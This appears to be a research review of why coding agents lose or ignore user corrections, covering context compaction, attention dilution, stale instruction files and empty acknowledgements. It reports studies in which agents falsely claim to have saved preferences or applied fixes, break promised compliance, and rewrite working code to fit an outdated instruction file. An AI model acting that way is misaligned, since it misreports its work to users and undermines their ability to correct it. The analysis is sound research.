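| What the summaries left out | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
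|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules, of 3 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| At least one rule (share of summaries) | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| All three rules (share of summaries) | 0% | 25% | 80% |

These figures count every rule absent from a summary, so a rule lost at the first compaction counts again at each later one, which makes models that compact often look worse. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the study's benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. But the models also differed at the first compaction, when both GPT models dropped more than one rule on average. Newer models have replaced all three.

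Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues explain the rise by the fact that each summary draws on the one before, and nothing puts a lost rule back. The losses are nevertheless much slower than the first compaction would suggest. If 0.92 of 3 rules disappear, each rule has a 30.7% chance of being lost and a 69.3% chance of surviving. At a constant rate, the expected number missing would be:

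- after one compaction: 3 × (1 − 0.693) = 0.92
- after three: 3 × (1 − 0.693³) = 2.00
- after ten: 3 × (1 − 0.693¹⁰) = 2.92

If every compaction lost corrections at the same rate, the predicted loss after three compactions would already exceed the loss measured after ten. One likely reason for the gap is that a rule that survives one compaction is more likely to survive the next. Before the first compaction, the rule is one sentence in a very long history. Afterwards, it is a line in a short summary, perhaps under a heading for constraints, and the next summariser can copy it.

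Differences between models would also make the average rate of loss fall over successive compactions. Suppose that at every compaction, each remaining rule has a 58% chance of being lost in half of all runs and a 3% chance in the other half. The first compaction then removes 0.92 rules on average. By the tenth, the first group has lost practically all three rules and the second group only 0.79, for an average of 1.89. That is close to the measured 1.93, even though the chance of losing a rule never changes within a run.

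However, the change in which runs are measured would probably raise the average loss somewhat even if no run lost anything after its first summary. Only runs with at least ten compactions count toward the tenth measurement, and most of those probably come from the GPT models, which compact more often and drop more rules. For a user, the model writing the summaries probably matters more than the exact number of compactions.

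### Real sessions and the gap between the studies

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions from *SWE-chat* that included a compaction. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to list the 269 user-stated constraints that still applied and to check each against the next summary. By its count, the summaries kept 81% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, judged slightly more strictly and put the figure at 75.5%.

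The losses depended heavily on the type of constraint. Summaries omitted 6.2% of feature requirements, which say what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which say how to work, and 36.8% of exclusions, which say what to leave alone. The percentages for the smaller groups are rough, since there were only 39 process instructions. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without being told what it must not do. Feature requirements also leave traces in the code. The ban on mocks is the type of constraint that summaries lose most, as are many corrections, because they tell the agent to stop doing something or to do it another way.

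The two studies measured different things, so their overall survival rates of 81% and 17% don't contradict each other. The mix of constraints explains part of the gap. More than a third of Salle and colleagues' constraints were feature requirements, whereas *Lost in Context Compaction* tests only rules about how to carry out the task. But process instructions still survived 64% of the time in the real sessions, so the mix can't explain most of the gap.

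The summarisers probably account for more of the difference. The real sessions came from Claude Code, while most of the systems behind the 17% were small downloadable models or didn't write summaries. A second test in *Lost in Context Compaction* helps to separate the two explanations. It uses 126 constraints that people had written in reports of real software problems, along with logs of agents working on those problems. These constraints were a natural part of the task, but none of the systems tested kept more than 28.6% of them. The test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

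The two studies also placed and scored the constraints differently. In the standard test, the constraint appeared once, at the start, and was often unrelated to the work that followed. It counted as preserved only if the summary still stated it as an instruction. In the real sessions, the constraint could appear at any point and could be central to the work, and it counted as preserved if the summary clearly implied it without stating it. The 81% is therefore the better guide to coding with a strong model, and the 17% mainly shows how badly weaker summarisers handle an isolated rule. Neither study looked at corrections separately.

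### What the agent does without the rule

Salle and colleagues tested whether agents break rules more often after a summary drops them. Among rules that came up again in the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). In ProgramBench, they checked whether the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. It did so in 23 of 3,940 cases for dropped rules (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 for preserved ones (0.3%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but with so few violations either difference could be chance.

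In the real sessions, 26 of the 33 violations were failures to comply with a constraint that the summary had retained. This is partly because summaries retained most constraints, but better summaries alone would still have prevented at most 7 of the violations.

Many rules also require something the agent would have done anyway. In the test with real software problems, the systems kept less than 30% of the constraints after compaction, but a model still chose the answer that followed the constraint 80–86% of the time. With the constraint restored, the figure rose to 93–98%. Because the model had only two answers to choose from, these figures overstate how often it would follow the constraints in open-ended work.

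Corrections are less likely to have this protection, because users make them when the agent's usual behaviour was wrong. A test with six of the invented constraints, in which the model wrote its own reply or tool call, is a better guide to corrections. The model complied 27.8% of the time when the constraint was absent from the history and 31.8% after compaction, so for rules that go against the model's usual behaviour, losing the text was almost as bad as never having stated it. When the constraint was restored after the summary, the model complied 99.7% of the time.

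Compaction does much less damage to task scores. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench and two tests of machine-learning research. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with context windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above.

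Salle and colleagues think the larger models kept performing well after compaction because the work itself stays on disk, where the agent can read it again. They call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". Scores on these benchmarks can't reveal a lost rule unless breaking the rule lowers the score. When Salle and colleagues gave zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as compactions accumulated, from 0.03 below the task average in runs with none to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. However, runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule.

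Compaction can also make an agent fail its task when it has few spare steps to recover. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts. The agent was stopped partway through each task, and one of twelve newer models reduced its history to a tenth of its size. The agent then had to finish in no more steps than its earlier successful run had taken. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some failures may be due to the step limit, since an agent that took a slightly longer route would fail even with a perfect summary.

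In the coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% when compaction came early to 86.1% when it came late and more of the work was on disk. At the late stage, an agent that received the half-finished files but no summary succeeded 71.9% of the time. These results concern knowledge about the work rather than rules, since the agent always kept the original task instruction, including any rules in it, word for word.

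### Context lost without a summary

Harnesses also commonly save space by deleting old tool results without summarising them. The version that Salle and colleagues tested keeps the latest turn and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and replaces older output with a short notice that it has been cleared. Corrections are usually in the user's messages, which this method doesn't clear, but when a user refuses a command, the refusal is recorded where the tool's output would have been. A harness that treats the refusal as ordinary output would eventually clear it, leaving the command in the history with no sign that the user had refused it.

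In 2026, a bug in Claude Code caused a different loss by removing Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that this reasoning normally stays there so that Claude can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. On 26 March, the company released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the harness cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude continued to work, but increasingly without a record of its reasons, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

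The bug deleted the model's reasoning but kept the user's messages. In the checkout session, the instruction "use the real test service" would have remained, but Claude's reasoning about which tests it applied to would have been lost. A correction could itself cause this, because the harness counted any message sent while Claude was using a tool as a new turn and deleted the reasoning behind the step in progress.

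Users had little chance of identifying the bug. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug. The logs that Tang and colleagues studied run to April 2026, so the bug may have caused some of the violations in them.

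## Older text in the context outweighing a later correction

A correction can stay in the context word for word and still have too little effect on what the agent does. When the agent in the checkout session installs its date library, the sentence "never npm" is sixty tool calls back, behind file contents, test output and the agent's own first `npm install`. Researchers have suggested that the amount of this text weakens the correction, that the correction's position matters, and that the model copies mistakes from its own history. The model may also take in the correction but give another source priority.

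Only priority has strong support from experiments on deployed coding agents. The evidence on length, position and copied mistakes comes mostly from puzzles, games and question-answering, so their role in coding sessions is largely inferred.

### How attention spreads over the context

A language model writes one token at a time, and it draws on the earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. It gives each token in the context a score for how well it matches the current position, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula:

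wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum runs over every token in the context. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. The weights add up to 1, so each new token lowers the weights of the others.

Suppose a correction is 20 tokens long and every token in the context has the same score. In a 2,000-token context, the correction gets 20/2,000, or 1%, of the weight. In a 200,000-token context it gets 20/200,000, or 0.01%, which is a hundredth as much. To hold its 1%, the correction needs a higher score than the text around it. If its tokens score higher by d, then:

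20eᵈ / (20eᵈ + 199,980) = 0.01

This gives eᵈ ≈ 101 and d ≈ 4.6.

The example is simplified, because a trained model doesn't score all tokens equally. It learns to give relevant tokens high scores, and because the formula is exponential, a token needs a score only about 2.3 higher to keep the same weight in a context ten times as long. The model also runs many of these calculations in parallel and in successive layers, so one can pick out a single sentence while others spread their weight widely. Models are nearly perfect on the standard "needle in a haystack" test, in which they must find one sentence hidden in a long document.

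Older text that also scores highly probably weakens a correction more than text that is merely present in the context. For example, when the agent is about to install a package, its earlier `npm install` matches the situation at least as well as the user's objection to that command.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention in small open models acting as agents in mazes, games and a simulated web shop (*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*). As the history grew, the share of attention on the model's own earlier responses rose steadily, while the share on the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) fell. The share on user messages stayed about level but was spread over more messages, so the average message must have received less.

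In these tasks, the user messages contained results from the environment, not corrections. The figures are also averages over all the attention in the model's last layer, so some part of the model could still have attended strongly to one particular sentence.

### Longer contexts

Context rot is a common name for a decline in a model's performance as its context grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. Chroma works on retrieval, which gives a model selected text instead of everything, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

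In the main test, each model answered a question from one sentence in a long document. The researchers kept the question and the sentence the same and added unrelated text. Performance fell as the document grew, and it fell faster when the question had less in common with the sentence. Corrections could be affected in the same way, since some have little in common with the action they rule out. "Never npm" shares a word with the command it forbids, but "use the payment company's real test service" shares none with the code for a mock.

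Adding one sentence that was on the same topic but didn't answer the question also lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further. One of the four gave advice that the writer no longer believed, which is similar to code that remains in a long session after the user has rejected it.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about past chats. The models answered from either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved both results but didn't close the gap. Without reasoning, the models generally did best on "knowledge update" questions, where a fact changes during the conversation. These questions most resemble user corrections, so the test gives no sign that updated information is especially hard to use.

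Dilution can't fully explain these results. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding document, all 18 models did better on average, although the amount of text was the same. Chroma does not explain the decline.

All of these models now have successors, and newer tests have had mixed results. Li and colleagues let three open models shorten their own histories after finishing part of a web research task. On one benchmark, the models' accuracy was 5.3 to 9.2 percentage points higher than in runs that kept the full history. Li and colleagues attribute the gain partly to removing stale text that would otherwise influence later steps. But the full-history runs had to stop when the context window was full, so some of the gain may come from having room to continue.

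*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that a long history alone did little harm to large models in a simple task. When the history was error-free, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at the hundredth turn. However, the history in that test was highly regular, unlike that of a coding session.

### Position in the context

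The evidence that a correction's position matters is weaker. Chroma placed the hidden sentence at 11 points in the document and found no notable difference. In another test, models copied a long run of one repeated word that contained a single different word. They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the start. But this task requires keeping count over thousands of words, which isn't necessary for following a correction.

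*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use a value less reliably when it is far from the edit in the context. Its tasks required three files to agree on a random value stored elsewhere in the project. Models that weren't given the value failed exactly the parts of the work that depended on it. When the value was supplied, they used it just as reliably at the far end of a 128,000-character context as right beside the edit.

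That context is roughly 30,000 tokens long, much shorter than many sessions. The facts also differ from most corrections because an agent can't write the correct code without the missing value, so it has a reason to look for it. An agent can install a package without recalling "never npm", and nothing in the task prompts it to look for that instruction. The result therefore makes it unlikely that coding models simply fail to retrieve distant text, but it doesn't show that they apply a distant prohibition at the right moment.

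### Earlier mistakes as examples

Language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. If the context includes a few solved examples, a model will usually follow their pattern, which is often what the user wants. An agent may also follow the pattern in its own history, even when that history contains mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a running sum. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add its number to the total. If the total was 30 and the next word stood for −7, the correct answer was 23. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share of these were wrong. They scored each turn on whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early error didn't count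 against every later answer.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no better at handling past errors. In the checkout session, the same tendency would lead the agent to treat its first `npm install` as an example to follow, even though the user objected to it.

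The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, whose accuracy was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes these models less likely to continue a pattern. They also note that the models' reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. A coding agent can rarely ignore its earlier work this way, because the next change has to fit the code it has already written.

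Sinha and colleagues also looked at logs of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in a test of general assistants, 33% in a web-shopping test and 48% in a household simulation resembled self-conditioning. But they found these cases by searching for notes about repeated mistakes, which doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

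Reasoning models were less resistant when they had to read a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions from strong open models, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions. The test used only 13 problems from AIME and 21 from HMMT, with 16 attempts at each problem.

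| Model | AIME, no draft (%) | AIME, one wrong draft (%) | HMMT, no draft (%) | HMMT, one wrong draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The strongest models lost little or nothing, and newer ones have replaced them, so the effect may be small in the models that coding agents now use. Nobody has measured it in those models.

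In a further test, the prompt included a statement that the draft was wrong and a warning not to copy it, but performance still fell on most of the benchmarks. The models' new answers also resembled the rejected ones. Answers in the Game of 24 are arithmetic expressions that combine four numbers to make 24, so a program can compare their structure. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than answers written without one.

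This is fairly close to what happens when a user rejects an agent's code. The rejection may be one short sentence, while the rejected code stays in the context in full. But most corrections contain more information than the label "wrong". For example, "use pnpm" also specifies what to do instead.

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In some conversations, the user stated a mathematics problem with some wrong figures and then corrected them one turn at a time. In others, the user added information gradually. The models often continued with earlier reasoning that the new information had made obsolete.

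The researchers had GPT-4o sort the failed conversations by cause. It traced 70–90% of the failures to the model's earlier responses and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn. The 70–90% figure is probably high because the researchers kept only problems that the model could usually solve when it received all the information at once, which removed many of the cases where it would have failed anyway.

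The final answer also resembled the previous response about equally whether that response had helped or misled the model. So the models seem to build on their earlier work without distinguishing well between its sound and faulty parts. Building on earlier work can also help, since Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved performance.

The assistant may also misunderstand the user, in which case no step in the history looks wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant records this as a flight before 6 p.m., and every flight it offers after that is wrong. When the traveller rejects an offer, the assistant learns that something is wrong but not which of its interpretations to change.

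The Loci method works backwards from the rejection. For each flight the traveller might want, it identifies which of the assistant's interpretations would have ruled that flight out. An interpretation gets a high score if it excludes many likely flights. The assistant can then check or drop the most suspect interpretation and keep the rest, whereas restarting the conversation would discard everything.

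Morosini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, play guessing games and then rank its earlier interpretations by how likely they were to be wrong. When Loci did the ranking instead, the model needed 41.1% fewer further exchanges on average to reach the right answer. The researchers suggest that the original misreading may also distort the model's attempt to find it. A user who explains exactly what is wrong makes the misreading much easier to find, so the result applies best to vague complaints such as "that's still not right". It hasn't yet been tested on coding agents.

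### Stale instruction files

A coding agent can also notice newer evidence and knowingly follow older text. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) showed this in October 2026 with two agents that developers already use. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI ran on GPT-6 Sol.

The experiment used 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently followed another. For example, the file might tell the agent to report messages with `print` although every module used logging. Each project included a feature request that required four or five such choices. Each of the 16 kinds of choice occurred in both directions, so that a model's general preference for logging, for example, could not determine the outcome.

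Each agent worked on every project four times, twice under normal conditions and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. There were 320 runs in total.

| Result | Claude Code, normal | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, normal | Codex CLI, with sentence |
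|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the stale file. Claude Code described the conflict in nearly every final reply, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. In one reply it wrote that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the working code as wrong.

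Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its normal runs (a quarter), it changed the existing code to fit the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. With the sentence added, 91.4% of all choices followed the existing code, and neither agent rewrote any of it.

Mohammadi and colleagues had found the same preference a few months earlier. In all 39 trials where the sources conflicted, across two harnesses, the agents followed a written standard over the code, even when this produced worse code.

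These experiments didn't include a user correction, so the agents weren't repeating corrected mistakes. But a stale file can easily cause an agent to repeat one. Suppose a user tells an agent to replace `print` with logging, and it does, but nobody changes the line in CLAUDE.md that says to use `print`. The next session loads that line, and the agent writes `print` again.

This problem can arise in many projects. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after their first version. Another study found that 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Xu and Wu also traced a case in the Supabase project, where an instruction file for agents listed React 18 as the dashboard's version for 13 days after the developers had moved it to React 19.

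### Priority and inattention

Xu and Wu attribute their result to how the instruction files and the code reach the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message before the task, introduced by a statement that its instructions override any default behaviour. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but with a weaker introduction. The code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, as tool output.

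Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the system and the user over text from tools. This protects users against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden commands for the agent. The same training can give an outdated line in an instruction file more authority than the current code.

*Harness-IF* (2026) supports the general ordering. It tested 12 leading models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and varied where each rule appeared. Across the models, rules in system prompts, project files and user instructions took precedence over rules in tool and skill descriptions.

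This differs from inattention, where the relevant text has too little influence because the model doesn't pick it out. Claude Code had clearly picked out the code's convention, since it described it. Codex CLI's failure to mention the conflict is harder to interpret, but it was able to notice the conflict, since it reported it in all 80 runs with the sentence instructing it to do so. The stale file and its place in the context were the same in both conditions. A user who blames inattention might repeat the rule or shorten the session, but neither would establish which source the agent should follow.

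The result clearly shows that a stated order of precedence can reverse the agents' behaviour. It is weaker evidence that training caused the original preference, because Xu and Wu didn't deliver the same stale rule as tool output, which would have isolated the effect of rank. The agents may also have assumed that the file stated what the team wanted and that the code hadn't yet been updated to match, which is sometimes true. The preference wasn't absolute either, since Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices when the conflict concerned how to store money or configuration.

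The explanation implies that the form of a correction matters. A message such as "use pnpm" ranks as a user instruction, so low rank shouldn't be the reason an agent ignores it. The hand-written rounding function reaches the model only as code. If CLAUDE.md contained an old rule to store prices as floating-point numbers, the agent might treat the user's exact decimal arithmetic as a violation of that rule and change it back to floating point. A denied command could be a weak correction for the same reason, since the denial notice replaces a tool's output, but none of these experiments tested that.

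The added sentence, which gives existing code precedence, could also work against a correction. In all 40 projects, the file was out of date and the code was right. But if a user writes "use pnpm, never npm" in AGENTS.md while the project still contains old scripts that call npm, the added sentence would favour npm.

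## Acknowledging a correction without changing the work

When a user corrects an agent, the agent usually agrees. A reply such as "You're right, I'll use pnpm" suggests that the correction worked, but the agent may not have changed anything yet and may repeat the mistake later.

### What an apology can be mistaken for

In the checkout session, the agent apologised for using npm. A user could take that apology to mean any of four things:

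1. The model has read the correction.
2. It intends to follow it.
3. It has changed the present work.
4. It will follow the correction later.

The apology is good evidence only that the model read the message, since the reply refers to it. The agent corrected its current work by reinstalling the library with pnpm, but it ran `npm install` again sixty tool calls later, so the correction had not lasted. Sometimes the agent fails to correct even the current work. In one *SWE-chat* session, an agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

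A model's intention is hard to check because researchers can observe only what the model says about it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models declared a strong commitment to compliance in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the declaration appeared in every run, it didn't help identify which runs would fail.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) includes a clearer example from a game in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Claude proposed that both cooperate in the next round, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In other exchanges, the agents cooperated after such proposals.

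### Why the reply does not carry out the change

An agent's reply and its edits are separate outputs, and the harness doesn't turn a promise in the reply into a tool call. If a user tells the agent to use pnpm instead of npm, the model has to write a command to replace any package it already installed with npm, then write the right command each time it installs something else.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared agents' promises with logs of their tool calls. In one task, agents had to read 50 files individually. Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so in all ten runs, then read the files in batches every time. An explicit ban on batch reading raised its compliance to 100%, but GPT-4o's stayed at zero.

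In another of Shin's experiments, a single correction led agents to follow the procedure in all 30 sessions. So the agents were able to do what they had promised, and a correction could change their work at once. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still have followed the procedure many steps later. All the models in the study are now old.

A promise can still affect later steps because it stays in the context as text. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents held to a position more firmly after defending it. In one setting, a DeepSeek model resisted a manager's improper order in 25% of runs with no earlier pressure, and in 95% of runs where it had already resisted a manager's verbal pressure. Some of that difference may be a selection effect, since the runs where the model resisted the first time may already have been more likely to resist the order. An agent that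 has only apologised also has less of its own text about the rule in context than one that has argued for it.

A promise about future sessions needs more than the conversation, because the next session starts without it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested replies such as "I'll remember that next time" by giving models 293 requests for later action, with and without the tools needed to carry them out. When four small open models had no tools and no information about what would persist, 45.9% of their replies promised something impossible or claimed an action that had not happened. For requests to remember something, the figure was 82.0%.

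Supplying a memory tool didn't fully solve the problem. The small models still claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved a preference when they hadn't called the tool. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, failing in 4.4% of replies without tools and never falsely claiming an action in 5,860 responses. It was also the study's judge, so it graded its own replies. A user can check such a claim immediately by looking for the saved note.

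### Traces of an interpretation the user has corrected

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured acknowledgement and revision separately. In their opening example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a software rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds root causes, but the memo still plays down the failure and is vague about the operational details.

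The September 2026 study used 290 generated dialogue tasks in writing, planning and coding, along with 20 hand-made pilot tasks and 30 harder hand-made ones. In each task, the user makes an ambiguous request and later clarifies it. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer Google models have since succeeded. They ran 7,160 trials and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the answers.

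The judge scored each final answer for contamination, meaning wording, content or structure left over from the interpretation the user had ruled out. A coding answer is contaminated if, for example, it accepts a new requirement for a function but keeps the inputs and outputs of the old design. The paper also gives an abstract formula for the score:

C = max(0, φ(y, z⁻) − φ(y, z⁺))

Here y is the answer, z⁻ the old interpretation, z⁺ the corrected one, and φ measures how well the answer supports each. Under this formula, an answer scores above zero only if it supports the old interpretation better than the corrected one. The judge used a broader test, looking for any traces of the old interpretation.

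Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash succeeded less often when the ambiguous request came before the clarification, although the dialogues contained equivalent information. Pro's success rate fell from 50.0% to 42.8%, and Flash's fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. When the ambiguous request came first, coding had the lowest success rate, at 24.4%, compared with 37.5% for planning and 69.3% for writing.

The next table compares what the models said after the clarification with what they did.

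| Task | Acknowledged the correction (%) | Revised the work (%) | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0 | 94.3 | 0.149 |
| Planning | 96.4 | 93.3 | 0.164 |
| Coding | 93.5 | 86.4 | 0.213 |

In coding, the models acknowledged corrections more often than they acted on them. In writing, they did the reverse, often changing the text without mentioning the correction. Lin and colleagues suggest that code is harder to revise because an early assumption can spread into its interfaces, data structures and control flow, whereas a writer can often change a passage without touching the rest.

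The coding gap of 7.1 percentage points is a difference between two totals. It isn't the share of conversations in which the model agreed and changed nothing, but it does set limits on that share:

- At least 93.5 − 86.4 = 7.1% of the coding conversations had an acknowledgement without a revision.
- At most 100 − 86.4 = 13.6% did, because the model revised its work in all the others.

So less than half of the responses in these short tasks were empty acknowledgements. But a revision counted even if it was incomplete, and the low success rate in coding suggests that many of the revised programs were still wrong.

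*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the feedback a revision addresses. Models attempted a task, received feedback after each failure and tried again, up to five times. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared 842 revisions with the feedback before them, and judged that 44% addressed all of it, 34% some and 22% none. In the coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

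A revision can also change the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-job adviser that was supposed to decline unrelated questions. The user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. When told it should have declined, it kept the answer and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then painting commissions. It failed to decline in all five attempts. A user who noticed only that the text had changed could have thought the model was responding to the feedback.

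### The case against forgetting

Lin and colleagues argue that their models remembered the clarification but had settled on one interpretation too early and did not fully give it up. They call this early posterior collapse. A posterior is the probability of each possibility after taking the evidence into account, and it collapses when one possibility receives nearly all the probability.

Bayes' rule shows why this would make a correction less effective. The new probability of an interpretation is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the clarification would be if that interpretation were right. Suppose the clarification about the memo is 20 times as likely if the user means a postmortem as it is if the user means a board meeting. The probability of a board meeting after the clarification is then:

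- starting from 50%: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 20) = 4.8%
- starting from 99%: 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 20) = 83%

The same message leaves an assistant that kept both possibilities open nearly certain which is right, but the other assistant still gives a board meeting the higher probability. Lin and colleagues can't observe these probabilities inside the models, so they infer them from the answers.

They first point out that the clarification was short, explicit and recent. The experiment was designed so that it was still in the context when the model wrote its final answer, so losing the clarification did not cause the failure. But the clarification could still have had too little influence for another reason, such as its position.

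The next premise, that the final answers contain traces of the old interpretation, depends on the judge's grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge and also one of the models tested, so it could miss the same leftover assumption when grading that it had missed when writing. It didn't obviously favour its own answers, since it gave Flash the higher success rates, but a check by people would be more convincing. The contamination was also mostly mild. With the full conversation history available, the average contamination score was 0.177, and only 1.2% of answers scored 2 or more.

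Lin and colleagues then point to the effect of order. If only the available information mattered, two dialogues with equivalent information should lead to equally good answers. They concede that recency bias, position in the prompt or general weakness at following instructions could explain some of the difference. But a simple preference for recent text should help a clarification that comes last, so a preference for early text would fit better. They also report that contamination didn't rise consistently in the ambiguous-first condition for every model, so the lower success rates may have had another cause.

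The last premise is that explicitly discarding the old interpretation should help. In a rollback test, the model was told after the clarification to drop its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the corrected requirement. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero.

A second test compared ways of responding to an ambiguous request:

| Approach | Committed to the wrong interpretation (%) | Average contamination |
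|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0 | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3 | 0.82 |
| Ask a question first | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Two phases: resolve the ambiguity, then write from the clarified request | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The paper gives only a total of 200 trials for all the supplementary experiments, not the number in each condition. The rollback percentages would fit 40 trials per condition, which would mean 7 successes without the instruction and 11 with it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues describe these tests as small checks of the mechanism, not as general solutions.

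The two-phase approach also works before the mistake, by delaying the answer until the user's meaning is clear. Rollback more closely fits the situation after a correction. In the checkout session, it would mean telling the agent to discard its rounding function and write a new one from the rule that 1.005 rounds to 1.01. Neither approach affects a second `npm install` sixty tool calls later unless the agent applies it again then. The study used short dialogues without tools, so its evidence covers the immediate answer, not whether a correction lasts.

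### Claiming to stop and then editing

In a different mismatch, an agent says that the code needs no further work but edits it anyway. In their October 2026 preprint, *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues studied this with refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. They used 50 small algorithm programs and 10 larger pieces of student coursework, all in Java. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to improve. Across five models in Claude Code and Codex, this produced 3,000 turns.

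Measures of code quality improved mainly in the first turn and then levelled off, but the agents kept editing and left the code unchanged in only 454 turns. A keyword detector searched for turns in which the agent said it was declining to edit, considered the code good enough or wanted a specific goal. The table shows how often those turns still contained an edit. For the coursework, the paper's text gives this figure only for Claude Opus 4.8.

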